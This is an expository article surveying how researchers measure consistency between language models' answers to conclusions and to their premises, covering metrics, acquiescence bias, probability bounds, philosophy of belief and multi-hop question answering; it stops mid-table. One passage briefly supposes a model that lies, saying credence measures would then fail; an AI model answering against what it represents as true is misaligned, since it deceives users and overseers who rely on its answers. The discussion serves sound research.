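# Consistency of language model answers to a conclusion and to its supporting premises

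## Conclusions, premises and how a model's answers to them are compared

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next, and it answers questions by making such predictions one after another. Researchers cannot read a list of the facts it treats as true directly from the program, so they have to ask about statements one at a time. The answers are sometimes inconsistent: a model may answer yes to a claim and no to the facts that support it, or yes to the facts and no to a conclusion that follows from them. Research on logical consistency tries to define and count these mismatches and find their causes.

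The premises "blackbirds are birds" and "birds have wings" support the conclusion "blackbirds have wings". In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) put several hundred such triples to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. If someone asks a model about each statement in a separate conversation, so that no answer can influence another, there are eight possible patterns of yes and no answers, counting anything other than a yes as a no.

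| Blackbirds are birds | Birds have wings | Blackbirds have wings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | everything affirmed |
| yes | no | yes | unsupported conclusion |
| no | yes | yes | unsupported conclusion |
| no | no | yes | unsupported conclusion |
| yes | yes | no | missed conclusion |
| yes | no | no | no mismatch |
| no | yes | no | no mismatch |
| no | no | no | no mismatch |

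A model that produces one of the last three patterns gets some facts about birds wrong, but its answers show neither of the inconsistencies discussed here.

### The terms

A model *affirms* a statement if it answers yes to "Is this true?", correctly answers a question about the fact, or gives the statement a probability above a stated threshold. Many papers write "believe" instead. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) say that a model believes X if it answers yes to "Is X true?", and add that a richer definition could also require it to answer yes to paraphrases and implications of X. The simpler definition makes it possible to detect a mismatch between a model's answer to X and its answers to the implications, because it doesn't require them to agree before the model counts as affirming X.

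A *premise* is a statement that supports a conclusion, alone or together with others. Premises *entail* a conclusion if it cannot be false when they are all true. The blackbird premises entail their conclusion only if "birds have wings" means that all birds do. Everyday generalisations are usually looser, so a model that affirms "birds can fly" and denies "penguins can fly" has made no mistake. The rules in *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", carry weights because they need not hold for every dog. Ward and colleagues discarded 593 of their 1,289 triples because they had wrong labels or contained sentences with no settled truth value, such as "A plant is not a tall plant".

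A *necessary premise* is one that follows from the conclusion, so affirming the conclusion while denying the premise is a contradiction. Neither blackbird premise is necessary. Blackbirds could, for example, have wings and be insects. In contrast, "Tom is a man" and "Tom is unmarried" jointly support "Tom is a bachelor", and each follows from it. A model that affirms that Tom is a bachelor but denies that he is unmarried has contradicted itself.

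An *unsupported conclusion* occurs when the model affirms the conclusion but fails to affirm at least one of the premises under test. The model may still affirm other, untested premises that adequately support the conclusion. A *missed conclusion* occurs when the model affirms all the premises but fails to affirm the conclusion they entail. In an example from the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the question-answering model Macaw answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether birds have wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings. Showing that either failure occurs does not establish that it is irrational.

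A *related inference* is a statement that follows from one the model has affirmed, usually together with other facts the model affirms. For example, "eagles lay eggs" follows from "eagles are birds" and the common knowledge that birds lay eggs. Researchers who test related inferences often start from a single affirmed statement and do not check whether the model affirms every other fact the inference needs. A failure on such a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model missed a conclusion than the magpie case, in which the model affirmed all the premises.

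### Three ways of failing to affirm

A model can deny a premise, abstain, or answer a factual question wrongly. Published counts generally treat all three as failures to affirm, although they are different events.

A denial commits the model to the sentence's negation. In BeliefBank, for example, the label "false" means that the system holds the negation to be true, so a "no" to "a poodle is a bird" amounts to affirming that a poodle is not a bird. An abstention carries no such commitment, and it may reflect a refusal habit or a formatting problem more than any gap in what the model can report. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences with words like "probably" and "might", and scored every reply other than yes or no as incorrect. Such replies made up less than 2% of the total for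 most models, but 61.5% for DeepSeek-R1 7B. Its overall accuracy was therefore only 20.2%, although it was right about half the time when it did answer yes or no.

A wrong answer to an open question falls somewhere between these. BeliefBank's authors print a real transcript in which a model answers yes to whether oxygen is colourless, then answers "blue" when asked what colour oxygen is. It goes on to name oxygen as the gas plants produce, and gives "green" as the colour of the gas plants produce. Anyone who asked only the yes/no question would have recorded "oxygen is colourless" as affirmed. Anyone who asked only the open question would have recorded a failure. (The open question does presuppose that oxygen has a colour, which can hardly have helped.)

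### How researchers elicit an answer

The most common method is to ask a yes/no question and restrict the reply. Ward and colleagues asked "Is the following true?", gave the statement, and told the model to reply with 1 for yes or 0 for no. This wording did not suit the Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so for those the researchers wrote a text that stopped where the next word had to be "true" or "false". An open question, such as "What colour is oxygen?", does not give the model a statement to agree with, but someone has to decide whether the reply matches the fact.

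Researchers can also use the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" before answering. These measure its confidence, and a threshold converts that confidence into a yes or no. The choice of threshold can create or remove a mismatch. If a model gives each blackbird premise 0.95 and the conclusion 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 counts it as accepting the premises but not the conclusion, while a threshold of 0.8 counts it as accepting them all. Researchers also can't take the raw probabilities at face value. Kassner and colleagues found in 2023 that their model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, and rescaled them before use.

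Answers can also change when questions share a conversation, because a model's reply depends on all the text it is given, including its own earlier replies. BeliefBank uses this by placing some of the model's earlier answers before a new question. The model, again Macaw, answered yes when asked on its own whether a swallow has gills, but no when its earlier answer "a swallow is not a fish" came before the question. Across all the questions, which covered 85 kinds of animal and plant, feeding back the earlier answers most likely to clash with a new one raised the share of applicable rules that the answers respected from about 72% to 81%. Feeding back randomly chosen earlier answers about the same animal or plant left it at about 72%. Feeding back a wrong answer can also introduce new errors. Given its earlier mistake "a poodle is not a mammal", the model withdrew its correct answer that a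 poodle is a dog.

Asking about the conclusion and its premises in a shared conversation measures something like the model's ability to stay consistent with earlier text in the conversation. Using separate conversations is a stricter test of what the model affirms, because it measures whether the answers agree without that text to influence them. The definitions above assume separate conversations.

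Written reasoning makes this distinction less clear. A model that writes "blackbirds are birds, and birds have wings" before it answers adds the premises to its own context, much as BeliefBank adds them from outside. One would expect fewer missed conclusions, but not necessarily fewer unsupported ones, because the model may still answer "no" to a premise from its written argument when asked about it in a fresh conversation. Hasan and colleagues switched off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so their results describe only direct answers. They also put the premises in the prompt, so a failure in their test is a failure to draw or reject an inference from given text and does not involve recalling facts.

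### Two rates with two denominators

The two failures need separate rates, because each can occur only among certain cases:

$$\text{unsupported-conclusion rate}=\frac{\text{conclusion affirmed, at least one premise not affirmed}}{\text{conclusion affirmed}}$$

$$\text{missed-conclusion rate}=\frac{\text{all premises affirmed, conclusion not affirmed}}{\text{all premises affirmed}}$$

Here is an invented set of 100 items, each with one conclusion and its premises.

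| | All premises affirmed | Not all premises affirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion affirmed | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Conclusion not affirmed | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The model affirms 80 conclusions but does not affirm every premise for 20 of them, so the unsupported-conclusion rate is 20/80, or 25%. It affirms all the premises for 65 items but does not affirm the conclusion for 5 of them, so the missed-conclusion rate is 5/65, or 7.7%. Neither rate includes the 15 items for which the model affirms neither the conclusion nor the full set of premises.

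Dividing by all 100 items instead would give 20% and 5%, and the two ways of counting can differ by far more than that. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, studied models that judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Contradiction is symmetric: if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. One of their models broke this rule on 18.1% of all sentence pairs, but on 59.6% of the pairs where the rule applied because the model had judged at least one direction to be a contradiction. Li and colleagues introduced this second, conditional measure because a model can lower the overall figure just by seldom meeting a rule's condition.

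### The tau measure

That conditional measure, *conditional constraint violation* or tau, has become the usual one in this literature. Kassner and colleagues, who in 2023 reported it for their REFLEX system, define it for rules of the form "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion":

$$\tau=\frac{N_{\text{violated}}}{N_{\text{applicable}}}$$

A rule is applicable when the model affirms its premises. The measure τ is the fraction of applicable rules that the model violates by failing to affirm the conclusion. Papers usually report "consistency", which is 1 − τ.

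With one rule per item, tau is the missed-conclusion rate. In the invented set it is 5/65, or 7.7%, so a paper would report a consistency of 92.3%, even though a quarter of the conclusions the model affirms have at least one premise it does not affirm. Tau counts only rules whose premises the model affirms, so changing the model's answers to the conclusions in the right-hand column of the table would leave it at 7.7%. If the model stopped affirming all 20 of its unsupported conclusions, the unsupported-conclusion rate would drop to 0. If it instead affirmed all 35 conclusions in that column, the rate would rise to 35/95, or about 37%.

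This design is reasonable for measuring whether a system follows its rules forwards, from premises to conclusions. However, a high "consistency" score provides no evidence about whether the model affirms the grounds for its conclusions, although the word can lead people to think it does.

Some studies partly fill the gap. BeliefBank includes weaker rules that run backwards, from "X has a tail" to "X is a dog, or a cat, or ...", listing everything with a tail, so a model breaks a rule if it affirms a conclusion but none of its possible grounds. Ward and colleagues report three scores, all restricted to triples in which the model affirms the linking statement ("a blackbird is a bird"). Their *coherence*, 1 − τ, is how often the model affirms the specific property in cases where it affirms the general one. *Contrapositive coherence* is how often it denies the general property in cases where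 it denies the specific one. *Bilateral coherence* is the share of all these cases in which the two answers match, whether both affirm or both deny.

GPT-4's three scores are 84.7%, 87.3% and 89.5%, which are enough to recover the whole table. Out of every 1,000 triples whose link GPT-4 affirmed, it must have affirmed both properties in about 399, only the general one in 72, only the specific one in 33, and neither in 496. Its missed-conclusion rate is therefore 72/471, or 15.3%, and its unsupported-conclusion rate is 33/432, or about 7.6%. (The second figure is calculated from rounded percentages and leaves out the cases in which GPT-4 rejected the link.) So missed conclusions can outnumber unsupported ones, the reverse of the invented example.

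### A model that always says yes

A model that answers yes to every question affirms every premise and every conclusion. Its unsupported-conclusion rate and missed-conclusion rate are therefore both 0, even though its answers are uninformative.

Real models can come close to this. The Macaw model in BeliefBank affirmed about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true. For example, it affirmed that a poodle is a bathroom. On a test made up only of true statements, it would have looked almost flawless. A test can avoid this problem by including statements that the model should reject. BeliefBank has rules of mutual exclusion (nothing is both a bird and a fish), and REFLEX pairs each statement with its negation and requires exactly one of the two to be true. Such a pairing catches an error cited by Cheng and colleagues, in which LLaMA-2 70B answered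 "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

Hasan and colleagues designed their scoring to address this problem. They measure a model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, and report the lower of the two as its *competence floor*. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, a coin-flipper 0.5, and a perfect reasoner 1. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, which looks slightly better than guessing, but it answered yes to nearly every plainly worded question, so it was right about 99.7% of the valid inferences and only 3% of the invalid ones.

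Negated questions also need careful wording. The 29 models together answered 29.2% of "Does it not follow that...?" questions correctly, compared with 58.4% of "Is it false that...?" questions, probably because the first wording can be read as a request for agreement. False statements in plain wording avoid this ambiguity and expose the bias nearly as well. When Hasan and colleagues recomputed the floor without negated questions, it was above 0.5 for 10 models instead of 9.

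The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took tasks on legal texts that offered two options and reworded them as yes/no questions about one of the options. In English, all five models then chose the option the question did not name more often, by between 31% and 203%. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means. His counts for the wording "Do you disagree that...?" do not fit this very well. Llama-3.1-8B picked one option 2,915 times under neutral wording, but only 1,390 times when picking it meant answering "no" to this question. The other four models show a drop as well. It does seem safe to say that turning a choice into "Is this so?" made these models less likely to answer yes, at least in English (German and Polish showed no clear pattern).

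Reluctance of that kind inflates both rates even when the model's reasoning is sound. Suppose a model would otherwise affirm all three blackbird statements but answers "no" 10% of the time, independently on each question. It misses 10% of its conclusions and leaves 19% of them unsupported, because a "no" to either of the two premises is enough (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).

### What chance alone produces

The same calculation gives a baseline for guessing. If a model affirms each of k premises with probability q, independently of one another and of its answer about the conclusion, the share of its affirmed conclusions that lack a premise is

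$$1-q^{k}.$$

For a model that answers by coin flip, this rate is 75% (1 − 0.25) with two premises and 87.5% with three. Its missed-conclusion rate is 50% regardless of the number of premises, because only the answer about the conclusion can be wrong. A study that tests more premises per conclusion will therefore tend to find more unsupported conclusions even if the models are no worse, so raw rates from studies with different numbers of premises are not comparable.

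Coin-flipping is a crude baseline for a model that affirms most statements. A better baseline keeps the model's actual rates of affirming but treats its answers to the premises and the conclusion as independent. In the invented set, the model affirms the full set of premises in 65% of the items and the conclusion in 80%. Under independence, it would not affirm all the premises for 35% of the conclusions it affirms, and it would miss 20% of the conclusions whose premises it affirms. The observed rates were 25% and 7.7%, so the answers are more consistent than chance, with a proportionally much larger reduction in missed conclusions than in unsupported ones.

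## What logic, probability and accounts of belief require

A missed conclusion makes a model's answers logically inconsistent, but an unsupported conclusion need not. Suppose a model affirms that blackbirds are birds and that all birds have wings, then denies that blackbirds have wings. Its three answers cannot all be correct. Suppose instead that it affirms that blackbirds have wings but denies that they are birds. The second answer is wrong, but it does not contradict the first, because many animals have wings without being birds.

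People often hold a conclusion without the premises a textbook would give for it. Someone may know that blackbirds have wings from seeing one or from a teacher, or may remember the fact but not where they learned it. Similarly, the sentence "blackbirds have wings" may have appeared in a language model's training text. A model that affirms a conclusion but not the textbook premises may therefore have other grounds for it. Its answers are contradictory only if it denies a premise that must be true for the conclusion to be true.

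A model makes a milder error if it accepts the premises but abstains on "blackbirds have wings", because the answers it did give can all be true together. It has only failed to draw a conclusion that follows from them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people don't have to draw every consequence of their beliefs, since most are trivial and would only clutter the mind. His argument justifies not considering whether blackbirds have wings until someone asks, but it is a poor reason for having no answer then.

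When a single statement entails another, the two failures are the same contradiction described differently. A model that affirms "Tom is a bachelor" and denies "Tom is unmarried" has missed a conclusion if "Tom is unmarried" counts as the conclusion, and has an unsupported conclusion if it counts as the premise.

### What premises guarantee when they are uncertain

Models are rarely certain, so the logical relations need a version for probabilities. If premises P₁ to Pₙ entail C, then C can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that C is false is therefore no greater than the probability that some premise is false, which in turn is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false:

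$$1-P(C)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-P(P_i)\bigr)$$

Rearranging gives a floor for the conclusion:

$$P(C)\;\ge\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-P(P_i)\bigr)$$

Low probabilities for the premises don't generally limit the probability of the conclusion C, because C may be true for other reasons even if every premise is false. A model can give each premise 0.1 and C 0.99 without breaking any rule of probability. But if C entails a premise, that premise is necessary for C and must be at least as probable, since it is true whenever C is. For example, a model that gives "Tom is a bachelor" 0.95 must give "Tom is unmarried" at least 0.95.

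Take three premises at 0.9 each. They guarantee only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for C. To see that C really can be as low as that, imagine ten equally likely cases. The first premise fails only in case 1, the second only in case 2 and the third only in case 3, and C fails in all three of those cases. Each premise then has probability 0.9 and C has 0.7. A model that affirms whatever it rates at 0.75 or higher would affirm all three premises and not C. A count of missed conclusions would include this item, although the probabilities are perfectly coherent. (If the premises were independent, the chance of all three being true would be 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is still below the threshold.)

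The table gives the floor for other cases.

| Number of premises | Each at 0.9 | Each at 0.95 | Each at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A threshold can also hide an incoherence. In the earlier example, a model gave each of the two blackbird premises a probability of 0.95 and the conclusion 0.85. Given those premises, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.90, so 0.85 is too low. With a threshold of 0.8, all three statements count as affirmed, so the answers appear consistent.

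If a conclusion can be true only when a premise is true, the premise must be at least as probable as the conclusion. So if the conclusion's probability is above a given threshold, the premise's must be too. When researchers use a threshold to convert probabilities into yes and no answers, accepting a conclusion but rejecting a necessary premise is therefore better evidence of incoherence than accepting several premises but rejecting the conclusion that depends on them.

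### Lotteries, prefaces and closure

Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox*, presented in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961), shows that premises can each be likely while the conclusion they entail is not. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Anyone who accepts every statement with a probability of at least 0.99 therefore accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these 1,000 statements entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The probabilities are still consistent, because the formula gives the conclusion a minimum probability of 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0. Kyburg responded by rejecting the rule that someone who accepts two statements must also accept their conjunction.

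In the *preface paradox*, which David Makinson introduced in a 1965 article, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. If the book has 300 statements, each with an independent 0.99 probability of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%. Makinson held that the author is rational even though the author's beliefs cannot all be true.

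Some philosophers instead reject the threshold, holding that a high probability is not enough for outright belief. On this view, a ticket holder should say only that ticket 1 will *probably* lose. This resolves the lottery paradox fairly well, but it helps less with the preface paradox, because the book's author has ordinary evidence for each statement in it.

Both paradoxes can excuse a missed conclusion when there are many premises or when the model is unsure of them. They excuse very little in a test with two premises to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 each, because the conclusion must then have a probability of at least 0.98.

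Philosophers also disagree about *epistemic closure*, the principle that someone who knows some premises, and knows that they entail a conclusion, also knows the conclusion or can come to know it by deduction. Some doubt it for arguments with many premises, because the risk of error builds up. Risk does not build up with a single premise, as the first row of the table shows, but Fred Dretske rejected closure even in that case, in "Epistemic Operators" (1970). In his example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is one. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like a zebra. But a painted mule would look the same, so Dretske concluded that the visitor does not know that the animal isn't a painted mule.

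Defenders of closure answer that this leads to very odd descriptions, such as that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra but does not know that it isn't a painted mule. They say instead that she does know it, from her general knowledge of zoos. The disagreement matters for a consistency test only if the model abstains. Dretske's argument allows the visitor to decline to say whether the animal is a painted mule, but not to say that it is one while insisting that it is a zebra. Closure applies only from premises to conclusion, so neither side requires someone who knows a conclusion to know any particular argument for it.

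### Do models' probabilities obey the axioms?

To apply these bounds to a model, researchers need a probability for a whole statement, whereas the model assigns probabilities to the next word. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that agree ("yes", "indeed" and so on), then do the same for all replies that disagree. The model's *credence* in p, or strength of belief, is

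$$cr(p)=\frac{\text{agree}}{\text{agree}+\text{disagree}}$$

The fraction excludes evasive replies. In practice, counting only "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation. The definition does not require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so a researcher can check whether they do.

The usual argument that a model's probabilities should be coherent rests on accuracy. Suppose a model gives a statement 0.7 and its negation 0.6. The *Brier score* measures its error by adding up the squared distances from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the statement is true, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If it is false, the score is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Lowering both numbers by 0.15 makes them coherent, at 0.55 and 0.45, and reduces the scores to 0.405 and 0.605. The coherent pair is therefore more accurate whether the statement is true or false. The philosopher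 James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however the facts turn out. Hofweber and colleagues apply his result to models that aim at truth. The argument supports only coherent probabilities, so it gives no reason to affirm a conclusion at 0.7 when the threshold is 0.75.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested how close two systems come to this standard: Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with written reasoning switched off. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct, such as "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" for a pair of sentences. The researchers asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, whether it was one of the other two, and which label applied. The answers can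 be checked against each other without knowing the right label.

The probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1. Jev's total was off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's was off by 0.293 when Li, He and Li took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply, and by 0.122 when they asked the model to write a number. With the first method, Qwen gave "no" the higher probability for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. It gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11, and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. Jev's errors were smaller, but variation between its answers to identical questions could account for an error of only about 0.013. Jev tended to give any single label slightly too high a probability, so its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

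One check tests the bound for a necessary premise. If the label is "neutral", it is not "entailment", so "not entailment" must be at least as probable as "neutral". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen, by the first-word method, in 14.5%. The rule is easy to satisfy when a model gives a label a low probability. If "neutral" gets 0.05, for example, almost any probability for "entailment" satisfies it. The rates are therefore less reassuring than they look beside the errors on negation. The questions also don't test the minimum probability that several premises jointly set for a conclusion.

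Results vary with the model. Li, He and Li cite a 2026 study in which Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills compared GPT-5 with human judges and found that its probabilities for a statement and its negation were almost perfectly coherent. Coherent answers are not necessarily useful, however. A system that gave every label 1/3 and every negated label 2/3 would pass all the checks but give no information about any item.

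### Whether a belief has to be coherent

The claim that a model's answers express beliefs only if they cohere is stricter than the claim that they should cohere. If a model affirms two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them, the stricter claim implies that it never believed the premises, while the weaker one allows that it believed them and failed to believe the conclusion.

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell defined knowledge as true belief, but he set a demanding standard for belief. "No belief stands in isolation", he wrote. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a condition called *belief⁺*. A model believes⁺ a statement p if it gives p high confidence, believes every statement that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies that p is false.

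If the condition is taken literally, no person has ever believed⁺ anything, because every statement has endless consequences. A student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has not worked out all the theorems would not count as believing the axioms. Sartwell himself claims only that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without having some related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues also offer a more workable condition, drawn from J. L. Austin, which covers only relevant consequences and requires them only with some probability. A researcher could then test whether a model knows which football team Lionel Messi plays for by asking which league he plays in. Someone still has to decide which consequences are relevant, and Fierro and colleagues leave open whether that means relevant to p or to the task the model has to perform.

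The formal version of belief⁺ also has a gap, because its conditions cover only what follows from a single statement. Neither "blackbirds are birds" nor "birds have wings" entails by itself that blackbirds have wings, so a model could believe⁺ both and still deny the conclusion, unless it also believed the two premises joined into one statement. And since the conditions concern what follows from p, they don't require belief in the grounds for p, except for necessary premises.

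Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that beliefs should meet, not as part of what makes something a belief. On their account, beliefs are distinctive because a false one is defective. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so anything that has beliefs ought to avoid contradictions. A person who fails to do so is irrational, whereas a toaster is *arational* because the standard does not apply to it.

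On this account, a model that has only learned to predict text probably has no beliefs. It may represent the world internally, but a false representation serves its purpose if it improves the predictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those representations, and coherence then follows.

But the text a model learns from is full of contradictions, unlike the world people learn from, so a model that contradicts itself may simply have learned its material well. Hofweber and colleagues accept this for models trained on text alone, but reply that training for truthfulness adds a second aim to that of imitating text. They acknowledge that the first aim remains, so when such a model gives inconsistent answers, nobody can tell whether it has failed to be coherent or succeeded in imitating its sources. Human raters may also reward what they believe is true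 rather than what is true.

As a remedy, they suggest training new models on text with a known amount of contradiction. They report an early result from such work, in which a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text. They take this as largely favourable to the idea that norms of rationality have an effect, but it is hard to see why, since a model with no aim except to predict its text would produce the same result.

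Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model internally represents statements as true or false and uses that representation to produce its output. On their account, a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the model's output. The coherence requirement can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

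Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan object that a language model only predicts sequences of words, so there is no reason to expect it to have a marker for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favours offspring, not true beliefs, but people still track the truth in many areas because it helps. A model might do so because it helps to predict text. Another objection is that their use of degrees sets no point at which inconsistency rules out belief. They would probably accept this, because they ask how useful it is to treat a representation as a belief, and an occasional missed conclusion need not make that useless.

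On a behaviourist view, believing something is just answering and acting in a certain pattern, so there is no inner state to look for. Kassner and colleagues use a very simple version as their working definition, on which a model believes X if it answers yes to "Is X true?" This definition does not require coherence, so a model that answers yes, yes and no to the blackbird statements believes the premises and disbelieves the conclusion. Other versions do require coherence. Donald Davidson thought that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are mostly consistent, so sufficiently chaotic answers would express no beliefs at all.

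Lying makes it hard to infer belief from answers, since liars say what they do not believe. Hofweber and colleagues concede that their measure of credence would fail for a model that lies, and limit it to what they call "revealed belief". They add that it is unclear whether a model has beliefs apart from the text it produces, which it would need in order to lie. A behaviourist could reply that liars' actions tend to give them away, so a wide enough pattern of behaviour would still reveal what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that models offer enough evidence of this kind. An economist can encourage honesty by paying people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot collect the money and may not be motivated by it. However, researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal workings far more closely than a person's brain.

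A behaviourist also has to decide which pattern of behaviour to use. Qwen's first-word probabilities leaned towards rejecting both a statement and its negation, while the numbers it wrote down leaned towards accepting both. A behaviourist can say that the model has no settled belief in such cases, which seems fair, but then a single yes/no question often won't be enough to establish that it has one.

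### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Speakers can be answerable for a claim even if they don't believe it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) gives the example of someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and watched others cross. She has good grounds to assert that the glass is safe, but she steps back and still expects it to give way. If she told others it was safe, they could reasonably hold her to the claim despite her fear.

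Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, build on this kind of accountability. An assertion creates *epistemic obligations*, which are further statements that the speaker cannot coherently deny. Anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France cannot coherently deny that Paris is a city in France or that France is a sovereign country. Some obligations require a particular answer to another question, while others only rule one out. A model that writes a proof must say yes if asked whether the proof is correct. If it calls a proof incorrect, it must not offer that proof itself, but it may offer a different one.

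These obligations cover necessary premises and related inferences, but not every ground a speaker might have. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) summarises the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, which is a better guide to grounds. On this account, an assertion is a commitment, and the speaker should have enough *entitlement*, or backing, for a commitment of that strength. Someone who affirms a conclusion with no backing has therefore done something wrong, even without contradicting anything. But any adequate backing is enough, so finding one premise missing does not show that the speaker lacks entitlement.

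To measure how well models keep their obligations, Arkoudas and Batzoglou take one set of a model's outputs and find the fraction f that its answers to another set of questions rule out. Their *epistemic stability index* is

$$\text{ESI}=1-\frac{\log(1+5f)}{\log 6}$$

The index is 1 if no outputs clash and 0 if every output clashes with some other answer. The logarithm makes it fall quickly with the first few clashes.

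They applied it to 300 problems in which a model had to prove a conclusion that did follow from the given premises. A program checked each step of each proof. From every proof with a faulty inference, the researchers took one faulty step and asked the same model separately whether it was valid. GPT-5.2, for example, inferred A15 from "A16 or A15" in a proof, but rejected that inference when asked about it directly. All nine models rejected every faulty step they were asked about, and on average rated the questions between trivial and easy.

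| Model | Proofs with a step the model rejects, out of 300 | Share | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

The share is easier to interpret than the index. Arkoudas and Batzoglou read the index as the probability that a proof agrees with the model's separate judgments, so they put GPT-5.2's chance of a clash at nearly 40%. The logarithm in the index makes that about twice the true figure of 19%. They also say a proof by any model with an index below 0.5 is more likely than not to contain a clash. Five models fall below 0.5, but only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have clashes in more than half of their proofs.

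The clashes are hard to explain away. A habit of answering "no" would not account for them, because the models also gave correct counterexamples to the faulty steps. The preface paradox does not explain them either. The author in Makinson's paradox suspects a mistake somewhere in the book but still stands by each sentence, whereas these models rejected a specific step they had written. They had offered a proof as correct and then denied a necessary premise of that claim, that the step was valid.

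The measure is harder to apply outside formal logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou leave the relation of obligation undefined, so someone has to judge what an ordinary assertion commits a speaker to. In proofs these commitments are clear enough, and a low score there is useful because it means the model can find many of its own mistakes if someone asks it about the steps one at a time.

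## Multi-step questions and the facts they depend on

A *multi-hop question* is one whose answer depends on combining two or more facts. Researchers can ask about each fact separately, even though the question doesn't list them the way a proof lists its steps. For example, "On which continent is Limonese Creole spoken?", from the dataset ComplexWebQuestions, depends on the facts that people speak Limonese Creole in Costa Rica and that Costa Rica is in North America. Costa Rica is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate answer that links the two facts.

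Researchers write a *sub-question* for each fact, such as "In which country do people speak Limonese Creole?" and "On which continent is Costa Rica?" They ask the model the sub-questions and the multi-hop question separately, mark each answer, and count how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs. If the model gets the multi-hop question right but a sub-question wrong, its conclusion is unsupported. If it gets both sub-questions right but the multi-hop question wrong, it has missed a conclusion.

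Neither fact here is a necessary premise, so a model that answers "North America" but names the wrong country has not necessarily contradicted itself. It may have found the continent without using the country, and much of this research investigates how models reach such answers.

### Three systems on HotpotQA

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, applied this design to DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three specialised systems from 2019. They used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two containing the necessary facts and eight on related subjects. A system can therefore find the answer in the text without relying on stored knowledge.

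A program split each question in two and predicted the bridge entity from the article titles. Human annotators then discarded questions that did not need two steps and corrected mistakes in the rest, leaving 1,000 examples. Here are DFGN's results when an answer had to match the expected one exactly.

| Sub-questions answered correctly | Multi-hop question right | Multi-hop question wrong |
|---|---|---|
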